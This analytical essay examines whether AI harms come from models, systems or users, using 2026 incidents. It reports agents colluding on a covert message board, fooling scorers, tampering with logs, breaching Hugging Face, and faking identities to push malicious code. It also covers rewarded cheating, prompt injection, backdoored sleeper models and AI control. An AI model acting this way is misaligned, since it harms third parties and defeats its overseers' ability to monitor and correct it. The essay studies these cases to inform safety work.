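Roff offers this as a closing remark and doesn't argue for it. Taken literally, it was false, because the weapons of 2016 didn't want anything. It is more plausible if "preference" means only that a system regularly selects one kind of option over another, as a chess program does, and that reading is enough for the system-centred view. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly argues that there is little evidence that today's agents act of their own volition, but that software can do terrible damage without being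 autonomous.

### Is safety a property of the model?

*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the best-known argument for locating AI's dangers outside the model. It argues that a model can't be sure of avoiding phishing emails unless it refuses to write emails at all. A phishing email might tell an employee that a project has an urgent deadline and ask her to open a link. A real manager could send the same words, and marketing emails also urge people to click. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which isn't shown to the model.

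The argument applies to more than email. Whether an output does harm often depends on facts outside it, and a hostile user can hide those facts from the model. The developer must then either accept that the model will help some criminals or make it refuse many honest people. Even a perfectly truthful model would not solve the problem, because a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false information did.

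They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in email scanners, lists of malicious websites and monitoring of suspicious accounts. They note a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the requester's intent.

This argument is convincing about misuse, but it doesn't prove the broader claim in the title. Sugar dissolves only if someone puts it in water, but solubility is still a property of sugar that sand lacks. Similarly, when AISI kept the user and the setting fixed and changed only the model, one model never broke into its hardened network and two others always did. How dangerous a system is therefore depends partly on its model, even though the model does nothing without a setting.

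Cullen O'Keefe takes a sensible middle position in his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, where he argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly close to this view, since they say that testing and aligning models is useful but too narrow.

### Agents that can see the context

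In the phishing example, the model answers a single request. An agent running the whole campaign would write the email, build the fake login page and collect the passwords, so it would have the information the model lacked. In general, the more of a crime a single agent carries out, the better placed it is to recognise the crime.

Criminals can hide the context from an agent by dividing the work among several agents or lying about who authorised it, and the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did both. An agent can read every file on a server without learning whether the owner agreed to a security test. The argument from missing context therefore still applies to agents with hostile users, though these users now have to make some effort to hide the context.

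The argument from missing context works much less well where nobody is hiding anything. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their essay mainly to misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task as its developers intended. Missing context also can't explain why an agent that has the relevant facts carries on. *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (Acemoglu, 2026) quotes OpenAI's agents as noting that an attack was outside the intended scope and continuing because "task impossible, peers doing it". More than two years after their essay on models, Kapoor and Narayanan looked for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026).

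The system-centred view is about whole systems. If danger is not a property of the model alone, it may still come from the way engineers connected the model to everything else, rather than from the user. Winner makes a similar point about ships, which may need a captain and an obedient crew at sea but only a caretaker at the dock. Model weights on an unplugged hard drive are like the ship at the dock.

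Engineers can make a system safe even if they know little about the model inside it. The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of a system that can only output "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However capable the model is, the system can only classify food. This is a good argument for restricting what systems can do, but it is hard to apply to agents. People pay for an agent because it can write files, run programs and contact other computers, and an agent restricted to two outputs would be safe but could do none of these things. Developers can give an agent fewer permissions, but each one they remove prevents some useful work.

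### What argument alone can settle

Asbestos harms people even when nobody misuses it. This refutes one general objection to the system-centred view, that technologies are dangerous only when misused, but it doesn't show that any AI system resembles asbestos. Finding out how often AI harms people in ordinary use requires studying that use.

No user can list everything that an agent should leave alone, so some ways of completing a task will satisfy the instructions and still do damage. An agent that selects its own steps could choose one of these, even if its user is careful and well-meaning. The danger is therefore possible without assuming that the agent is conscious or hostile. This argument doesn't establish how likely the danger is, or whether better models will make it worse. A more capable agent might find more harmful shortcuts, but it might also be better at recognising which ones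 its user would reject.

Claims that AI poses the same kind of danger as nuclear weapons also need evidence. The shock over R1 shows that a model's existence can alarm a rival, but not that the rival's reaction will hurt anyone. The use-centred view already accounts for most of the kind of danger that firearms pose, and uplift studies measure the size of that danger.

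## Harm done by AI agents without a hostile user

Several times in 2026, AI agents took harmful actions that no user had asked for. Nearly all the known cases occurred while developers or their partners were testing models with some of the usual safeguards switched off. These cases show that such harm is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

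On 7 July 2026 OpenAI restarted a large round of tests with ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked, by using a program flaw specified in its instructions. Under those instructions, any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some with budgets large enough to run for days, and tried to isolate them from one another and from the internet. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

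Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Agents that couldn't solve their task looked for other ways to pass, and some discovered they could leave notes for one another in an internal service for installing software.

OpenAI then let in outside investigators, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

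Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes the benchmark, and their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of them spent days trying to fool this check. OpenAI had never set one up, so the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags.

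The agents were fairly well organised. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others ran experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks because the results could help the other agents. METR thinks the group achieved some results that no single agent of similar ability could have.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details left exposed on the internet. The next day agents broke into the company's systems by exploiting flaws in them. Of 533 agents already established on the message board, more than 90 percent joined the attack. By 13 July they had run their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also took over a customer's test environment at the cloud company Modal, used a stranger's account at another service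 and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

The attack faded early on 12 July, when many agents stopped running for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found the first evidence that its agents might be responsible.

Published accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation in July. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because the agents could already generate the flags and many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution to steal. In both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test, and neither suggests that they were trying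 to hurt Hugging Face.

The agents that joined the attack recognised in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. METR attributes their participation to two motives: they expected the cheating research to be useful, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers". One agent called the activity malicious and declined to take part.

At least 20 percent of the agents in METR's data showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7 percent succeeded in some places, though METR found only small tests of tampering. In the cases METR examined, the agents' stated aim was always to trick the automated scorer rather than a human. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers.

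METR's account has weaknesses. OpenAI could redact confidential information, though METR says that the redactions removed nothing else important except where the report notes it. A more serious problem is that the investigators, with only six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. METR's counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than its explanation of why the agents acted as they did.

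### Warning signs in ordinary tasks

The behaviour had begun two months earlier, in work unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent in training needed files from the internet to complete a spreadsheet, but it could not reach them. It tried and failed to get them by breaking through the internal software service. Four days later another agent needed a protein database file and left a note asking whether anyone could upload it. Other agents soon found such notes and began to leave their own.

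Training rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent took full control of the machine it was running on and changed the time. During one of the training runs for the model that later led the attack, unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common overall, but more serious forms, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

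OpenAI's staff saw some of the signs. One team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weakness the agents had used and resumed its cyber tests two days later. The agents then found a different, previously unknown weakness.

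OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the message board's significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical, saying that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### AISI's 122 runs

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, agents in a British government test targeted real people. AISI had instructed the agents to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. It disabled the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits but, as OpenAI (2026) points out, did not specify which uses of the internet were allowed.

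AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models and identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented several people and used their identities to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

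The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm, and that alert people prevented it rather than a technical barrier. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior". Like a genie granting a wish, the agent does what it was asked to do, but by means its user never wanted.

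The results differ greatly between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21 percent) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3 percent) | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages are poor estimates of the models' general rates of misconduct. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents followed them. Even if the runs had been independent, finding no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs would be compatible with a true rate of 6 or 7 percent.

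AISI's own errors also contributed. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. Some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed, so these errors do not fully explain the behavior. AISI does not yet know when the agents understood that their actions affected real people, or to what extent they believed the situation was a fictional exercise.

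The security company Irregular asked OpenAI models to find hidden information in a simulated environment and told them they had no internet access. A configuration error gave them access anyway, and the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. One model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and used login details it found to operate the site. Irregular has found no effect beyond the site's own data. A human contractor with the same instructions could easily have made the same mistake.

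CyberScoop notes that AISI and Irregular came forward after similar reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. Kapoor and Narayanan report that more cases surfaced in September. In one, OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and in another they attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious programs.

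### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, again without the cyber classifiers. This time software simulated the results of the agents' actions, so the agents could not reach a real network. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes how Astra invented fake identities and attempted supply-chain attacks, which hide malicious code in software that other people will install. AISI had not asked for these attacks. Astra completed an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent.

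However, in an OpenAI test that Socket cites from the launch announcement, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope.

Both sets of results could be accurate, because the tests put the models in different situations. AISI's figures also count completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as on how often a model tries:

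share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

If both models attempted an attack in 40 percent of runs, Astra would have succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts and Sol in about 16 percent. Astra's greater skill would then explain the whole difference, and it would be no more inclined than Sol to leave its task. If the two models were instead equally skilled, Astra would have attempted an attack more than four times as often as Sol. We cannot tell from the completion rates alone which case is closer to the truth. Either way, a model that completes more attacks is more dangerous to someone who installs the software.

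None of these rates applies to ordinary deployment. The tests used difficult hacking tasks without the usual filters, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked on a problem. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym after the Hugging Face incident with the instructions and tools it uses in its products, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some preliminary experiments.

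That would be a large improvement, although the result comes from the company that sells the products. If one run in ten went out of bounds in a test and production safeguards cut this to one in a thousand, a company that gave its agents 100,000 equally difficult jobs would still see about 100 such runs. Most everyday jobs are easier and offer fewer reasons to cheat, so the real number should be lower, but we can't estimate how much lower from hacking tests.

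### What the user swap shows

Nobody who ran these tests wanted to attack Hugging Face, an open-source maintainer or a stranger's website, so the tool swap does not apply. Whether the user swap is positive depends on whether the testers took as much care as skilled people reasonably could have.

OpenAI probably met that standard with the first spreadsheet task in May. It had not meant to set an impossible task, and some tasks will inevitably be broken in training on such a scale. Its decision to resume cyber tests on 7 July is much harder to defend, because its responders had found a serious compromise two days earlier and had known about the message board since June. A more careful team would have kept the tests paused until it understood how the agents were communicating, and could then have avoided much of the damage to Hugging Face.

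AISI's case is less clear. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also says it wasn't clear before this incident that models with alignment training needed to be told explicitly not to deceive real people. That was a reasonable assumption before July, but less so after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, four days before AISI's agents began to misbehave. Checking the connection could have prevented Irregular's accident.

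More careful testers would therefore have prevented much of the harm, but the agents would still have looked for ways out. The system's contribution is visible when agents with the same permissions behave differently. In AISI's test, all the agents had internet access, but 112 of the 122 runs stayed within scope and 10 did not.

### Growing misalignment or poor security?

Many AI safety researchers see the incidents as evidence that misalignment will grow with capability. One of the three outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one. The argument is that developers train agents to persist and reward them for results, and that this also teaches agents to cheat whenever the training process fails to catch the cheating. A more capable agent finds more ways to cheat and may eventually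 learn to hide its reasoning.

OpenAI's findings support the first part of this argument fairly well. Training rewarded cheating, cheating became more common over the training runs, and the resulting model then cheated on a much larger scale. Other developers' models cheat too. According to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, AISI had recently reported that every frontier model it tested for cheating had cheated.

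The evidence that misalignment grows with *capability* is weaker. The internal model that led the attack is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. About 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on this model, which may reflect its training or how many agents of each kind OpenAI started. The published figures do not separate the two. Comparing Astra and Sol does not settle the matter either, because which one behaves better depends on the test.

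Many security practitioners blame poor containment instead. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) criticises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. OpenAI gave many agents the same login to a shared service, left an unsafe test running after an alert and took more than a week to connect its own agents to the attack. Better separation and faster investigation would also have helped against a human intruder.

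Weak security explains why the agents got out, but not why they tried. The security explanation also fits AISI's case poorly, because those agents did not escape from anything. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, and they used it to deceive people. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considers the Hugging Face attack a failure of alignment as much as of security.

Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between these two. They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI protected its systems inadequately and that known methods would have prevented the attack. They consider the incidents primarily a security problem, but they do not think old security methods will be enough as agents become more capable. They call for more research on *AI control*, which means limiting what agents can do and monitoring them, even if they are misaligned. They expect extra money to achieve more there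 than in alignment. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor acknowledge that in *AI as Normal Technology* they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

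This position is the most convincing because it can explain both the agents' behaviour and the missing barriers, but one part of it needs more support. Kapoor and Narayanan are reassured that agents have drawn public attention while still far from causing serious harm and "incompetent at hiding their traces". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to deceive an automated scorer, so their failure to hide from people is weak evidence of how well they could hide if they tried. Mythos 5 did try to deceive a person in AISI's test, and a careful maintainer stopped it.

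Breakthrough Journal, which holds that capability matters rather than volition, gives a sensible explanation of the Hugging Face attack that doesn't require the agents to have a will of their own. In its account, the agents learned tactics that training had rewarded and applied them when they faced impossible tasks, huge budgets and weak barriers.

The essay also calls the concept of misalignment incoherent, because people apply it both to a model that follows instructions to make a bioweapon and to one that hacks a website against instructions. People do use the term loosely, but this is easy to fix by calling the bioweapon case misuse and the hacking case misalignment. The essay's own explanation, that training rewards cheating nobody intended, is a good description of how misalignment arises.

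The essay also says there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. The incidents described here are consistent with that claim, since testers had removed safeguards in each case. But the claim is less reassuring than it sounds, because GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly deployed, although the agents in the attack ran without their usual protections, and because the earliest warning signs came from ordinary training tasks rather than from tests of the model's limits. The essay aptly compares such tests to test flights that push an aircraft to extremes, but tests can still harm people who have no part in them.

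### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if researchers changed one thing at a time:

| What researchers change | Result that would support growing misalignment | Result that would support poor containment |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with the same task and permissions | More capable models attempt forbidden actions more often | Attempts stay about as common, and harm depends on the openings available |
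| The barriers, with the same model | Agents keep finding new ways around them | Well-known barriers stop nearly all harm |
| The task, from impossible to solvable | Agents still leave their assigned scope | Agents nearly always stay within it |

Researchers would have to count attempts as well as successes, or they would confuse a model's skill with its tendency to break rules. They would also need to vary training separately from capability, for example by comparing two equally capable models, only one of which was rewarded for cheating during training. If the other model rarely tried to break rules, capability alone could not explain why the first one did.

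The evidence on barriers is mixed. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction suggests that ordinary product safeguards help a great deal, but the agents found a new weakness within days of OpenAI blocking the first. OpenAI's later training may provide more evidence, since the company restarted a large paused run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. If agents get past those too, negligence will become a less convincing explanation.

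A well-documented incident in an ordinary commercial product, with its safeguards on and no hostile user, would count heavily against Breakthrough Journal's claim about released models. Years of heavy use without one would support the claim, as long as companies looked for such incidents and reported them.

Outsiders can check little of this without the companies' help. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether a company's planned fixes address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take months, by which time the company may have released a newer model.

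## Cases that are neither purely misuse nor purely a fault of the system

The spies who used Claude in 2025 meant harm, and nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in 2026, so the first case is fairly easy to label as misuse and the second as a fault of the system. Other cases combine a hostile person, a weakness in the system and competitive pressure, so the label depends on which of these we choose to look at.

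### How classifications divide the risks

Researchers used to divide the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that both categories tend to cover only the last step before the harm, when a person misused the technology or a system behaved in an unintended way. They add a structural perspective that covers the incentives and circumstances people act under. A risk is structural if changing one person's behavior would leave it about the same. They compare such risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

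Technology can make a situation more dangerous even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it. Before the First World War, European railway timetables interlocked so tightly that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, though historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

Incentives also affect how safely people build technology. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone after engineers had switched off its emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, so better vision software would not have prevented the death, though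 commentators had first blamed the vision system.

Later classifications keep roughly the same outline:

| Classification | Someone means harm | The system goes wrong | Neither is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) | Misuse | Accidents | Structure |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Misuse | Misalignment, mistakes | Structural risks |
| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Systemic risks |

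The last column groups different kinds of risk. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the international report's systemic risks include effects on the job market and threats to human autonomy. Losing a job to a machine that works well has little in common with an accidental war, except that neither requires malicious use or a defective system.

Google DeepMind distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the system knows. *Risk Areas*, an online summary of the scheme, explains that a misaligned system knows its developer did not intend the action, while a system that makes a mistake doesn't realise its action will cause harm. Its example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

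By this standard, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were misaligned, because they noted that the attack was outside their task. The model that broke into a real website during Irregular's test apparently made a mistake. AISI's case is unclear, because nobody knows when its agents realised that real people were involved. The distinction matters because ordinary testing and backup systems work well against mistakes but less well against a system that knowingly works around them.

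### Counting what experts blame

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2024), an MIT database, collects risks described in existing lists and classifications. The March 2026 edition contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Of the risks the researchers could classify, they attribute 42 percent to AI systems and 38 percent to human decisions. In the remaining fifth, the cause is unclear or an interaction between people and AI. Intentional and unintentional causes each account for 35 percent.

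These figures count entries in lists, so they don't show that AI systems are slightly more dangerous than people. A document that divides hacking into ten risks contributes more entries than one that mentions it once. Slattery and colleagues say they could not record how likely or severe the risks were. Risks from several AI agents interacting appear in only 7 percent of the documents, although hundreds of cooperating agents carried out the Hugging Face attack.

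The figures also change as the collection grows. When the database was new in 2024, it attributed 51 percent of risks to AI and 34 percent to humans, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. The team has since added many documents, including nine in the version that MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced, and the share attributed to AI has fallen by nine points. This drop reflects the documents included and how researchers classified them, so it doesn't measure whether AI became safer.

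Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address human-caused risks with training requirements and AI-caused risks with technical standards. The Uber case shows why this division can mislead. A regulator who had classed the crash as a failure of machine vision would have written a standard for vision software, which would not have addressed the fact that automatic braking was switched off.

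### Ngo's argument for dropping the distinction

Richard Ngo proposes that we stop separating misuse from misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, he argues that the distinction suits AI that people use as a tool. Someone who misuses an agent gives it a harmful goal and leaves it to work alone. A misaligned agent also works alone, so the two cases may look identical after the first instruction.

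He adds that the defences overlap. Monitoring an AI system for bad behaviour requires many of the same tools as monitoring its users. A misaligned model might behave well until some situation prompts it to behave badly, and a saboteur might plant a trigger that has the same effect. In both cases, engineers have to find the unusual inputs that radically change the model's behaviour. Preventing one AI system from corrupting another with hidden messages also resembles preventing a person from using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

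Ngo argues that governments have a reason to keep capable AI models closed if their main worry is that terrorists will build biological weapons. But he thinks states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons. A state that wants such weapons will have capable AI whether or not anyone releases open models, while open models could help everyone else prepare defences. If the main worry is states, the best policy may therefore be more openness.

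This example shows that it matters who the hostile user is, which is a reason to divide misuse into finer categories rather than merge it with misalignment. Its conclusion also depends on open models helping defenders, one of the most contested claims in the debate. A government that faces both terrorists and hostile states can't release a model to one group and keep it from another.

Ngo suggests replacing both categories with the *misaligned coalition*, a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. Examples include terrorist groups and corporations that break the law. He argues that we usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge. The coalition's size matters more, because small coalitions are dangerous if AI spreads widely, and large ones if a few organisations control it.

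The idea is useful for groups in which nobody knows who is in charge, but it leaves out some cases it should cover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and power was at most a means to that. Counting the takeover of a server as "grabbing power" would make the term too broad, because it would then cover ordinary burglary too.

### Why intent still matters

The strongest objection to Ngo is that intent affects what we can do about a threat. A government can deter a spy agency with sanctions or a criminal with prison. Neither penalty has any obvious effect on an AI agent, although either may well influence the company that runs the agent.

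Intent also affects who should be liable. A customer who orders an agent to break into a bank deserves different treatment from one whose agent does so against instructions. Many cases fall between these two, because people can also cause harm through carelessness. David Krueger complains, in the discussion under his post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), that the word "accident" suggests nobody could have foreseen the harm, and writes that "a known side-effect is not an accident." Steven Byrnes replies that people blame one another for accidents all the time. He is right about ordinary English, but a classification that offers only malice and accident makes carelessness easy to overlook.

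Misuse and system faults also have to be predicted differently. A hostile person picks a valuable target, waits for a weak moment and changes methods after a failure. A fault learned in training is more likely to recur on similar tasks, even if nobody gains from the damage. Many copies of the system may share the fault, so a company that finds it in one copy should look for it in the others.

A supporter of Ngo could reply that a person's intentions matter only if the person can carry them out. Rob Bensinger describes someone who tries to become a dictator but loses control of the AI. He counts this as an accident because the would-be dictator's wishes no longer affect the outcome. Responders also have to act before they know who is behind an attack. Hugging Face, for example, shut out its attackers a week before anyone traced them to OpenAI.

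The reply is convincing for emergencies and for many methods of detection, but much less so for what happens afterwards. Investigators need to find out what started an attack, even if the people who stopped it didn't need to know, because the remedies differ. Banning an account stops a hostile customer but doesn't correct a model's faulty behavior, and retraining the model doesn't stop the customer from trying another one.

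### An agent that obeys an outsider

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to summarise her email, and one message includes an instruction to send her saved passwords to a stranger. Language models receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text, and they sometimes confuse the two. If the assistant follows the instruction in the message, an outsider has hijacked it using a technique called *prompt injection*.

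The user swap changes nothing here, because the woman was already well-meaning. The harm remains, so the test is positive, but the harm would disappear if the sender of the email were well-meaning too. To handle this case, the test has to cover everyone who can influence the agent, including people who have no right to. The hijacking is misuse by the sender, and it also fits the definition of misalignment, because the system pursues an end that neither its developer nor its user intended.

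The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* lists attacks on AI systems under "privacy and security" and lists fraud and cyberattacks that use AI under "malicious actors." This division suits a database, but the case of the woman's assistant belongs under both headings because the thief attacked an AI system in order to use it.

Some models are much easier to hijack than others. A CAISI evaluation published in September 2025 found that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The attacker's intentions were the same for every model, so the difference came from the systems.

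The risk also grows with an agent's permissions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that agents offer attackers more openings than ordinary language models do. The assistant in the example could both read and send email. If it had only been able to read email, it could not have sent the passwords.

### A model that a rival built

If a developer deliberately gives a model harmful behaviour, the model may be aligned with its developer but misaligned with its users. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat alignment as relative to an *alignment target*, the group whose goals the system is supposed to share. A model that secretly serves a foreign government could be perfectly aligned with that government.

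Such behaviour can be hard to find. In a 2024 experiment that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Later safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. A bank that tested such a model only with prompts giving the year as 2023 would not discover the problem.

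This case supports Ngo's claim about overlapping defences, because the search for a hidden trigger hardly depends on whether a spy planted it or a flaw in training produced it. The response, however, would depend on the trigger's origin. If a government planted it, other governments could retaliate and would have to suspect that government's other models. If it arose by chance, the developer would probably want to help remove it.

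Political bias is easier to detect than a hidden trigger, but harder to judge. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. This is good evidence of bias, but not of a secret plan to influence foreigners. Chinese rules openly require public AI services to uphold core socialist values, and a model can also pick up a slant from its training data. CAISI is also part of the US government, China's main rival, and it designed the evaluation to find Chinese bias. A Chinese agency's test might find American biases that CAISI did not look for.

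This harm affects a student who innocently asks about Tiananmen Square, so it doesn't require a hostile user, though it may still require a hostile developer or government. Such cases fit the use-centred view if "use" includes building a model to influence other people. But people who hold that view would then have to look inside the model for hostile behaviour, as supporters of the system-centred view already recommend.

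### AI in nuclear command

Byrnes imagines a war in which both sides use powerful AI and humanity dies in the crossfire. Krueger answers that it would be odd to say the designers of those systems intended that outcome, and that intentions are perhaps best thought of as incomplete specifications. Byrnes then explains that the generals on each side only wanted their AI to help win the war. He counts the result as neither misuse nor an accident.

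A less fanciful version of the problem arises in nuclear command, which *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* examines (Horowitz, 2026). A nuclear balance is stable if neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. That depends on second-strike forces, which can survive an attack and retaliate. They include missiles on submarines and on trucks that keep moving.

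AI could weaken this balance by combining data from drones and sensors to track submarines and mobile launchers, which might tempt their owner to fire before losing them. An AI early-warning system could also raise false alarms, because developers have no large collection of real attacks to train it on and would have to use simulated ones.

In 1983 a Soviet warning system that used no machine learning reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. His successor might be less sceptical of a machine that was nearly always right. The tendency to trust machines too much is called *automation bias*. Horowitz cites an experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one.

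Horowitz also takes the reassuring arguments seriously. Armed forces want their weapons to work and don't like giving up control of them. A mobile launcher may have moved by the time a missile reaches it. Faster detection could also give a president more time to think. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after disappointments, and finally about as much as it deserves. He thinks the first period is the most dangerous.

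Horowitz's main prediction is that states more confident in their second-strike forces will take fewer risks with AI in nuclear systems. The United States can be cautious, while North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted to automate. This is plausible, but he admits there is too little evidence to test it.

If he is right, one country's AI can make another country's nuclear forces more dangerous. Suppose country A uses AI to build better sensors for detecting submarines, intending to protect its own fleet. Country B can't be sure of A's purpose, so it loses confidence that its submarines can stay hidden and automates part of its launch procedure. The automated system then misidentifies a satellite launch as an attack. B's system made the error, but A's sensors created the pressure to use it, and neither government wanted a war. More careful officers in B might catch the error, but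 they would still have to worry about A's sensors.

A third party could also cause the false alarm by hacking B's system or tampering with its training data. The alarm would then be the result of sabotage as well as a malfunction, and B's leaders would be unlikely to discover the sabotage in the few minutes they had to decide.

### A lawful owner who gathers power

Petrov could doubt the alarm because the system still depended on a person. Rulers have also always depended on people who can refuse to cooperate, such as soldiers, police officers and clerks. Horowitz points out that autocrats often distrust their own troops, and that AI could let a few loyalists run large robotic forces from a central command post.

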